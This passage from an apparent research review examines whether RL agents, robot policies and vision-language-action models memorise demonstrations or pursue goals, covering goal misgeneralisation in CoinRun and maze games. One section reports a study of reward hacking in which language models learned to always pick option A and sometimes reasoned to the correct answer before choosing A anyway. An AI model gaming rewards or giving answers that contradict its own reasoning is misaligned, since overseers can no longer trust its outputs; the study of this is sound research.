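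A gap between training and test scores does not show what the agent stored. The agent might have stored a route for each level it recognises, or heuristics that depend on some feature of the training levels. The scores can also mislead, because they depend on how the experimenter chooses the agent's actions. A trained network gives each action a probability, and the experimenter can either draw actions at random with those probabilities or always take the most probable one. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with random play. In the Procgen game Miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when drawing from the network's probabilities and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action, while random play scored 1.17. Someone who used only the second method might have concluded that the agents had merely memorised their training levels.

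Memorisation is more likely in Heist, another Procgen game. After longer training on 200 levels, agents scored 6.94 on those levels, against 3.54 for random play. The longer training did not improve their score on new levels, which in the shorter runs had been indistinguishable from random play.

The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right, so even an agent with a perfect score on new levels may be heading for the end of the level rather than the coin. A later section describes what happened when researchers moved the coin.

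### Habits created by the agent's own route

An agent can also come to depend on a regularity that exists only because of how it behaves. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*. Its main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A green or purple signal indicates which goal gives a reward of +1. The other goal gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its own location, but it sees the signal only at the start and has to remember it.

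1. Early in training, the agent wanders. Its location says little about which signal it saw, so it needs to remember the signal to choose the right goal.
2. It then settles on two shortest routes, going up after a green signal and down after a purple one.
3. From then on, being on the upper route always means that the signal was green. The agent can choose the right goal from its location alone.
4. Nearly all its new training data come from these two routes, so nothing penalises the network for ceasing to use the signal.

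Because of confounding, the reward at a location can differ depending on whether the agent went there itself or was put there. When the agent follows its usual policy, arriving at the green goal always earns +1. If an experimenter put the agent there regardless of the signal, it would earn +1 or −1 depending on the signal.

Suau and colleagues tested this by adding ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from the upper route to the lower one or vice versa. They trained agents with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's recent behaviour. The agents' scores in the icy maze rose early in training and then fell, while their scores in the ordinary maze stayed high, so the later training made them less robust.

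To check that the signal was responsible, the researchers also swapped only its colour in the network's remembered observations and measured how much the network's choice of action changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the swap had a strong effect near the goals. By 100,000 steps, it mattered only at the start.

The result is a heuristic rather than a replayed sequence of moves. The agent is closed-loop, since it chooses a sensible next step based on its current position, but it can still move steadily toward the wrong goal.

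DQN did well in both versions of the maze because it learns from a store of past experience, which still included its early exploration. When Suau and colleagues cut the store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN also did worse on the ice. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones during training prevented the decline in this maze and in one other. It did not help in a third, where the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor before opening a door at the other. Random steps apparently brought the agent to the door without the key too rarely.

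*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a version of the key maze to explain why the details of training matter. Some methods strengthen an action in proportion to its value, Q. Others use its *advantage*, which is Q minus the average value of the situation as the network represents it. In the example, a network has begun to ignore the key and represents only the agent's location. Beside the door, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it.

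| How the agent behaves | Visits to this cell with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| Takes the best action 90% of the time | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q, the common visits keep strengthening "move right", and the rare visits without the key do nothing to weaken it, because moving right then has a value of 0. With the advantage, the common visits soon have almost no effect, while a rare visit without the key pushes strongly against moving right. Only the agents trained on advantages coped with being started near the door. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of training data. Suau found that this removed the benefit, which may explain PPO's failures in the earlier work. Both studies used only three small mazes designed to produce the problem,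 so they don't establish how common it is elsewhere.

### Responsive play without a represented goal

An agent that keeps its score under sticky actions cannot be relying on one fixed sequence of moves, but it may still have only a set of reactions and no representation of winning. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. Trained agents learn to use this cue and return the ball from all over the court, but they play worse if someone hides the opponent or changes how it moves.

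Sticky actions would not expose this shortcut. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for games with randomness, classes them as noise that affects only what the agent's own actions can influence. The opponent follows the ball by the same rule as before, so the shortcut still works.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shortcuts by making Atari games easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars stand still, and in a version of Pong, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. The agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, meaning that the game repeated the previous action with the usual probability of 0.25. Even the most robust of the standard deep-learning agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 modified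 games. People who had practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the 15.

An agent may pursue a goal but fail to recognise it when colours or shapes are unfamiliar, which could explain some of these failures. Blüml and colleagues therefore also tested agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance, so poor vision probably doesn't explain all of the failures. This doesn't prove that the agents lacked goals, because they may not have known how to reach them, like the rat whose pellets moved to a second lever.

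Some recent planning agents do better on new levels. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, after training on 50 tasks, an agent called Skipper succeeded on new ones significantly more often than the methods it was compared with. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent that reasons about the rules as it plays still performed well on 256 unseen layouts of simple games such as Minesweeper, which the paper presents as evidence of understanding rather than memorisation. Stored solutions to the old layouts can't explain this result, but good enough heuristics for reading the numbers in Minesweeper could.

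## Robot policies that replay their demonstrations

In *imitation learning*, a system learns a task from recordings of a person or program doing it. Each recording pairs the robot's camera images and joint positions at each moment with the movement that came next. Training adjusts a network until it produces similar movements from similar images, usually without any reward. A network can fit the recordings perfectly just by storing the movements.

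Replaying a whole recorded demonstration open-loop rarely works on a real robot because small errors add up, much as sticky actions make a memorised sequence of Atari moves fail. A robot can instead look at the scene, replay a short stretch, then look again and pick the next one, and there is evidence that one popular kind of robot policy does this.

A *diffusion policy* borrows its method from image generators. In training, a program adds random noise to demonstrated action sequences, and a network learns to estimate the noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. To act, the policy reverses the process:

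1. It starts with random numbers in place of the next few movements.
2. The network estimates which part of the sequence is noise, given what the cameras show.
3. The program subtracts some of that estimate and adds a little fresh noise. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until a clean action sequence is left.
4. The robot carries out the sequence, takes new images and starts again.

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that diffusion policies work well on robots because they overfit. On this account, the network has memorised the demonstrated action sequences and uses the images only to select one. The paper points out that these policies ought to generalise badly, because developers typically train networks with over 100 million parameters on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, and continue training even when the error on held-out data is high, which is a standard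 sign of overfitting.

### Thirty demonstrations of grasping a cup

To test this, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup. They gave it one demonstration for each of 30 cup positions, spread evenly over the workspace except for an empty square in the middle. One camera was fixed and another was on the robot's wrist. They then made four kinds of change:

- They put the cup between training positions.
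- They slowly moved it from one training position to another through the empty square.
- They slowly moved it out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left it at a training position but added unfamiliar objects or shadows, or replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

They measured replay with a similarity score, 1 − a/b, where a is the average distance between the policy's path and the closest demonstrated path, and b is the distance between that demonstration and the second closest. If the two demonstrated paths are 4 cm apart, a path halfway between them scores 0.5, a path that stays 2 mm from one of them scores 0.95, and an exact replay scores 1. The score measures only how closely the policy replays a demonstration, so a path that misses the cup can still score 1.

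When the cup was between positions used in the demonstrations, the policy closely followed one of the four nearest demonstrations. If it had learned to reach for the cup, its path should have fallen between the demonstrated ones. The policy also replayed training sequences when the fixed camera showed a cat or a dog, and it tended to replay the same one or two demonstrations when given unfamiliar images.

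The result with the cats and dogs is the most striking, but the in-between positions are better evidence of replay, because there replaying a demonstration and reaching for the cup require different movements. With the cats and dogs, the wrist camera still showed the real scene and the cup was where it had been in training, so a policy that was reaching for the cup could also have taken the demonstrated path. In two of the seven scenes with distractions, the policy picked the wrong demonstration, which is hard to explain as reaching for the cup.

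### A policy that really is a lookup table

He and colleagues then built an explicit version, the Action Lookup Table (ALT). A network turns each frame of the demonstrations into a short list of numbers, called a code. Training teaches the network to give similar codes to two altered copies of the same frame and dissimilar codes to different frames. The table stores each code along with the demonstration and the moment it came from. As the robot runs, ALT encodes the current images, finds the most similar stored code and plays the actions that followed it. If even the closest code is too different, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar, so the robot can do something safe instead.

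With the cup at the trained positions, both policies completed the task every time. ALT took about 0.009 seconds to choose its actions and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. A cruder lookup table that compared raw pixels found the right demonstration in every matching test but completed only 63% of its runs on the robot. This suggests that much of the skill is in judging which stored scene is most like the current one.

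ALT's success shows that retrieval is enough for this task. But, as with Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs, matching behaviour doesn't prove that the diffusion policy also works by retrieval.

### Retrieval that looks like pursuit

A policy like ALT is closed-loop, so it can easily appear to be pursuing the cup. Suppose someone slides the cup to the left while the arm is reaching for it. The new image resembles frames from a demonstration in which the cup was further left, so the policy switches to that demonstration and the arm follows the cup. The policy can also recover from a nudge if the arm ends up somewhere a demonstration passed through.

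Retrieval can work even for cup positions that nobody demonstrated. If the demonstrations cover a square grid of positions 4 cm apart, the cup is never more than about 2.8 cm from one of them, so a gripper that tolerates a 3 cm error will pick it up anywhere on the grid. A table 40 cm square needs 11 × 11 = 121 demonstrations. If the task also involves a saucer that can be anywhere on the table, and each combination of positions needs its own demonstration, the number rises to 121² = 14,641.

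Counting successful grasps can't distinguish replaying demonstrations from pursuing a goal, but the robot's path reveals more. If the experimenter gradually moves the cup from one demonstrated position to the next, a policy that locates the cup should adjust its aim smoothly, whereas a policy that retrieves demonstrations should keep the same aim until the cup is about halfway, then change it abruptly.

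### When more data should produce generalisation

He and colleagues do not claim that diffusion models always memorise. They trained small and large networks to generate points on the outline of a star:

| | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| About 146 parameters | Erratic points | A shape more like a hexagon |
| About 9.5 million parameters | The same 20 points again | The whole star |

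He and colleagues think today's diffusion policies are like the large network with 20 points. Theory also gives a reason to expect memorisation. They cite a finding that the exact optimum of the usual diffusion training objective can only reproduce training examples, so a network generates something new only if it falls short of that optimum. They expect large networks to generalise if the demonstrations are dense enough to cover the possible movements, though in 2025 they thought this was beyond the state of the art.

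The main challenge to the memorisation account is its scope, because the robot evidence comes from one task and 30 demonstrations. He and colleagues say they don't know whether ALT would keep up on larger datasets, and recent policies learn from far more data. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained *CogACT2* on about 2.5 million robot demonstrations before fine-tuning it for particular tests. It generates movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that also turns noise into actions. If this method forced a policy to replay demonstrations, CogACT2 should fail whenever a task requires a different movement, but it succeeds in about a third of such cases.

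### Instructions, missing objects and nonsense

Those results come from tests of *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' starting positions too small to see.

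Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, made larger changes. They tested OpenVLA, an openly available model, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. Success rates fell from above 90% to near zero under some changes to the objects' positions or to the task. Zhou and colleagues also describe individual failures:

- When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup, though the instruction was still to pick up the dressing.
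- When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.
- When the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot fetched the dressing as usual.
- The robot could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both.

Not all of these results are strong evidence of memorisation. A nonsense instruction gives an agent nothing to follow, and if a scene has always come with the same task, doing that task is a sensible guess. With the soup, the robot may have mistaken one container for another. Moving the bottle is a better test, because the bottle is still visible, the instruction is clear and only the movement has to change. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was moved more than 0.2 simulator units.

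The abstract's claim of a collapse to 0.0% is too strong for π0.5. That model still had some success when positions changed by up to about 0.4 units, and in one of the four groups of tasks it succeeded in 38% of runs with changed positions. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 20%, 17% and 8% for the other three groups. When the tasks were changed, π0.5 succeeded in no more than 1% of runs in any group.

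Xu and colleagues argue that robot policies ignore instructions because of their training data. A demonstration contains many images and movements but only one instruction, so a network can learn to predict the movements from the images alone. Without using any language, they first train the part that generates movements, and then they add instructions. Across changed positions and tasks, this raised average success to 27%, compared with 11% for π0.5.

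A policy can ignore instructions without having memorised movements. For example, it might skilfully reach for the salad dressing wherever the bottle is, even when asked for something else. Moving the bottle tests whether the policy adjusts to the bottle's position, while asking for a different object tests whether the instruction affects what it pursues.

### Failed perception

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven aspects of the same tasks, including the lighting and the camera's position. Moving the camera cut π0's success from 94% to 16%, and starting the arm in a different pose cut it to 7%. Success fell almost to zero when they blacked out every camera, so the policies they tested were not replaying movements without using camera input. When they blacked out only the fixed camera, three policies that also had wrist cameras succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

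If the arm reaches for the wrong place after the camera moves, the policy may be aiming for the bottle but misjudging where it is, though this can look like replaying a memorised movement. Moving the camera makes the same pixel correspond to a different point on the table, and a policy trained with only one camera position has had no chance to learn the correction. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) changed only the hardware set-up, such as the camera's position, and several policies lost more than half their success on long tasks.

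Two remedies that used no new demonstrations suggest that some of these failures are perceptual. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) expresses its movements relative to what the robot currently observes instead of in fixed coordinates, which helped most when the camera or the arm's starting pose changed. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict features of what its camera would show a moment later, as well as actions. Its success rate on a sample of LIBERO-Plus tasks was 80%, compared with 61% for the same design trained on actions alone. This evidence is indirect, though, and *RoboSeed* (2026) warns that comparing success rates across kinds of change does not establish what causes the failures.

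Tests that move an object are harder to interpret. If the bottle hardly ever moved in training, the network could succeed without learning to locate it, so memorising its position and failing to see where it is may be the same defect. A probe could help by showing whether the network's activations contain the bottle's actual position. If they do and the arm still goes to the old place, poor vision doesn't explain the failure.

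Changing only the instruction rules out unfamiliar images as the cause of failure, because the scene looks just as it did in training. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the policies tended to keep fetching the soup.

A policy can also score lower because it moves clumsily. In one group of tasks with changed positions, Xu and colleagues' policy did worse than π0.5. It usually followed the instruction correctly but sometimes failed to avoid an obstacle.

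### What newer policies can handle

By late 2026, policies had become much better at handling most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates from Fei and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues. The last two rows are from LIBERO-PRO.

| What changes | π0 | π0.5 | CogACT2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 15.8% | 78.4% | 91.1% |
| Arm's starting pose | 6.6% | 73.6% | 93.0% |
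| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 80.8% | 95.5% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Background | 78.5% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 89.0% | 95.9% |
| Extra objects or a shifted target | 70.4% | 84.5% | 90.2% |
| Objects in changed positions | 0% | 20.8% or 28.2% | 32.7% |
| A different task in a familiar scene | 0% | 0.75% or 25.3% | 33.5% |

Where π0.5 has two figures, the lower is the average of Xu and colleagues' results and the higher is from Liang and colleagues. They may have used different fine-tuned versions of the model. Whatever the reason, results for the same named model differ so widely on this test (0.75% and 25.3%) that we can learn little from small differences between policies.

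CogACT2 can reach a familiar place from an unfamiliar start, but it usually fails when the object is in a new place. This pattern fits the parcel robot that headed for the end of the corridor better than the one that replayed a route. Retrieval could also produce this pattern if the policy returns to a demonstrated path and then follows it.

Liang and colleagues also built a test in which the first camera image is identical and only the instruction differs. CogACT2 succeeded every time when told either to press a stapler or to lift it, so it does not ignore language altogether. But when the instruction specified one of six orders for stacking three coloured blocks, it succeeded in only 10.8% of runs. A policy that always used the same order would succeed in 16.7%, provided it never dropped a block. Poor handling is unlikely to be the main problem, because CogACT2 stacks three blocks in over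 90% of runs on the standard version of the task.

The best results on changed tasks come from a system that learned without demonstrations. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a general-purpose model that takes camera images as input, reasons in text and outputs the gripper's next position. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for completing the task.

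On the original LIBERO tasks, it succeeded in 74.4% of runs, well below π0.5's 96.9%. But it still succeeded in 57.4% of runs when the task changed and 57.5% when objects swapped places, while earlier published results for π0.5 average 0.75% and 20.8%. π0.5 still did better when only the wording or the objects' appearance changed, since the demonstrated movement still worked in those cases.

Anyone choosing between the two systems by their scores on the standard benchmark would therefore pick the one that depends more on its demonstrations. The systems differ in too many ways to show exactly what causes the difference, but reasoning seems to matter. When Tang and colleagues had their model reason less before each move, its success rate on LIBERO fell to 21.9%.

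### Tasks that need new information

A stored sequence is least useful when the robot has to find something out first. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) introduces ten such tasks in simulated kitchens. A robot may have to search cupboards for an object, lift mugs to read the labels underneath, or try sliding bolts to find out which ones block the others. The hidden facts vary between runs, so the right actions do too.

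Liu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 5,000 demonstrations, which included searching and failed attempts, and tested it in kitchen styles it had not seen. It solved the bolt puzzle once in 50 runs and never completed any of the other nine tasks. They attribute these failures to small errors that build up in unfamiliar scenes and to the policy's lack of memory for what it has already tried. The result is consistent with memorisation but doesn't establish it, because π0.5 may have failed at handling objects as well as at exploring. They ran separate tests of basic skills, such as opening a drawer, only on general-purpose models.

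The general-purpose models did better despite having no training on these tasks, though the best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in only 24% of runs. Liu and colleagues analysed the failures of three models. The most common problem was failing to gather the necessary information, which accounted for 38% to 41% of failures. Errors in physical execution accounted for 19% to 23%.

In the bolt puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 96% of the puzzles when a cover hid which bolts blocked which, about the same as without the cover. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94% to 37%, and in about half of its failed attempts it pulled a blocked bolt at least three times without changing its plan. Claude had no demonstrations of the puzzle to replay, so repeating an action that doesn't work is not enough to show that a model is replaying a demonstration.

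## Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

A system that does more than replay stored cases must have learned something its successes have in common, but successes usually share several features. In CoinRun, every successful run goes a long way to the right and ends at the coin, which sits beside the wall at the end of the level. An agent that has learned to reach the coin, reach the wall or keep moving right will earn full reward as long as the coin stays there.

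Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold before goal misgeneralisation can occur:

- Training is varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills.
- There is a *proxy*, another goal that goes along with the reward in training but comes apart from it in the new situation.

Agents generally need varied training to pursue the wrong goal competently, because without it they tend to memorise action sequences and have no skill to apply when the situation changes. The wrong goal must also have matched the reward in training, or the agent could not have scored well there. An agent that meets both conditions may still learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues think almost every real task meets them, so the outcome depends mostly on which goal the network's inductive biases make easier to learn. Developers usually prevent memorisation by training on more levels, but this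 helps to bring about the first condition.

### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and no other reward. They then put the coin at a random reachable place in each level. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

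Even an agent that ignores coins will hit some of them, so the researchers calculated how often such an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin slightly less often than an agent ignoring it would have. The coin may therefore have had a small influence on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training method, and their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so those agents were apparently hitting it only by accident.

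The goal the agent pursued instead is less obvious, since moving right and reaching the end wall both fit its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found evidence for both, in different parts of the same network. Their training method, PPO, produces a policy and a *value estimate*, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. On 950 images from different stages of levels, the value estimate was much higher near the end than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

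The researchers then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall. If the policy had been seeking the situations with the highest value estimate, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The policy had learned to move right, so anyone predicting the agent's behaviour from the value estimate, which had learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, would have been wrong. Langosco and colleagues note that behaviour could go astray in this way even if the value estimate had learned the intended goal.

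### How often the goal has to move

Slightly varying the coin's position during training made a large difference in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and placing it randomly in more levels reduced misses further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of every training level. Their agents then collected coins anywhere in a level, including places where no coin had appeared in training.

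Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner, using a larger region for each new agent. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was by then often elsewhere.

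Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain how an agent can still pursue a proxy goal after training in which doing so sometimes lowers its reward. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy lowers the reward in a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy then scores within α of the best possible average. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops anywhere within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this agent. The proof shows only that this can happen, because it doesn't account for inductive biases.

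They measured how large α has to be in three maze games, trying values from one level in 100,000 to one in ten.

| Intended goal | Proxy | Share of levels that must separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Reach the dish it usually sits on | About 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

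Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. A second program searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more practice on them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in levels where the cheese has moved, so those levels soon make up a larger share of its training. In theory, if training gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of the levels.

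In practice, every regret-based method they tried trained agents to pursue the cheese rather than the corner when the two were in different places in only 1% of levels. The most advanced method succeeded in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on an exact calculation of the best possible reward. When it had to estimate this from the best score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. Agents seldom get high scores by chance in that game's informative levels, so the estimated regret was too low. The approach also needs a way to create or find informative levels, and a reward that is correct in them.

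### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared anywhere in the maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line was in the way). This is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the mouse to pursue lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward does not show which they wanted.

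For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to check whether the original agent had learned to pursue yellow, as it appeared to have. They found that the original set-up shrank each image before the agent received it, which made lines vanish about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. In some of the tests, the agent may therefore have had only one visible object to go to.

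They fixed this by redrawing the objects and reduced the mazes to 5 by 5 squares. Of 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line, most still preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But many of the same agents chose the line when it was green.

The reason seems to be how images reach the network. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow object appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find the yellow line using either. On a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can see a yellow gem but not a red line. When agents had to choose between a red line and a green one, roughly half chose each. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something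 about shape as well.

These 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. In another group of 512, trained to reach a white line, only one competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that a finding about one trained network may not hold if the network is retrained with the same procedure.

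### Steps that outlive their usefulness

A proxy can also be a means to the reward. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent usually gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

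Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in which only the length of the game changed. An agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. It trained in games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were almost always useful. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in games of 100 steps didn't have this problem, because their training included times when no monsters were left.

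An agent's own improvement can also cause the shift. Another of their agents earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down all the trees in most of its worlds and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

Outside games, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which the model asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking at least one question first. Gopher could equally well have been following the pattern of the examples, which all began with a question, and the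 test does not distinguish between these explanations.

The examples also include image classifiers, such as one that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. InstructGPT is a more doubtful case. This early OpenAI model was trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training questions were mostly innocent, "give an informative answer" would have fitted them as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so training may have rewarded such advice, in which case the fault would lie in the reward. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the collection doesn't show how common it is.

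### When the answer is always A

A language-model version of the CoinRun experiment shows how little can separate a wrong goal from a stored response. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. In one version of the training, option A was always correct. Training rewarded only correct answers, but a model could earn the reward without doing any mathematics.

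On new questions with the correct option in random positions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about chance. After the same training with shuffled options, it got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time, while the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so size alone doesn't determine which models take the shortcut.

Some models kept their mathematical ability. They worked out the correct number in their written reasoning and then chose A anyway. A simple check of the last number in the reasoning found this in 29% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers and 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's. When a second language model judged the answers, the figures were 43% and 66%. These are probably too high, because the judge also found this mismatch in up to 31% of answers from small models trained on shuffled options.

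Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Under the definition used in this report, "choose A" is hardly a goal, because it specifies the model's own move rather than an outcome. The model is closer to the rat that has learned to turn right. In one test with a harmful option and an honest one, the 1.5B model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was A, and never when it was B. A model pursuing harm would have chosen the harmful option in either position.

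The response was also hard to remove. After 200 further training steps with shuffled options, some models went back to normal, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on a small set of general-knowledge questions. Good results on the retrained task would therefore have been misleading.

### Scoring what agents prefer

Most of these experiments offer an agent one kind of choice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young offered their agents hundreds, to find out whether the choices were consistent with one another. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents had one stage of training, with a single goal. The other 96 also had a second stage, with a different goal for all but eight of them. Brown and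 Young then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times each. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

Nothing in this training had taught the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been haphazard. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, as in chess ratings, and assumed that

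P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If A scores 100 more than B, and B scores 100 more than C, an agent should pick A over B 64% of the time and A over C 76% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the agent reached the higher-scoring object more often in 89.73% of these remaining pairs. That average also covers 190 further agents from an extended experiment, in which training mazes could contain an unrewarded object.

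Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, and crosses influenced them more than any other shape. An agent trained on red crosses mostly sought crosses, but one trained on red diamonds mostly sought red things. These results don't necessarily conflict with the mouse's choice of the yellow gem, because red, green and blue objects each appear in only one of the three image grids here, so the ambiguity of yellow does not arise.

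Early goals also persisted. An agent that first learned to reach blue diamonds and later learned to reach red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, later training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left its preference for the new one weaker than it would otherwise have been. This resembles *blocking* in animals, in which a signal that already predicts food prevents the animal from learning much about a new signal presented alongside the first.

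### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training changes those numbers.

1. A table of weights converts the ten numbers into values for the four colours and six shapes. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
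2. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the model assumes that the agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).
3. The simulation adjusts the ten numbers step by step to increase p + τh(p). Here h(p) is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest at p = ½, so this term stops p from rising all the way to 1. The goal's value levels off at 1/τ, or about 1.43 for the fitted τ.
4. For a second goal, the simulation carries on from the numbers that the first one left behind.
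5. In a test with two objects, the predicted chances of reaching A, B or neither are in the ratio e^(v_A) : e^(v_B) : 1.

All agents have the same table of weights, τ and starting value. Brown and Young fitted these 57 numbers to the observed choices.

A simplified calculation shows how this produces persistence and blocking. If all values start at zero and training on one feature doesn't affect the others, the goal's features share the rise to 1.43 in proportion to how readily the network learns each one. The fitted figures for how readily it learns them are 8.88 for crosses, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamonds.

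| Value of | After red cross only | After red diamond only | After red diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Cross | 0.95 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

When the second stage begins, red is already worth 0.81, so the red cross needs only about 0.6 more. The cross shape therefore gains less than half of what it would have in a new agent. The diamond shape keeps its value because the new mazes contain no diamonds, so nothing discourages the agent from seeking them. In this simplified version, a red diamond ends up worth 1.65 and a red cross 1.43. The retrained agent would slightly prefer its old goal, even though it performs well on the new one.

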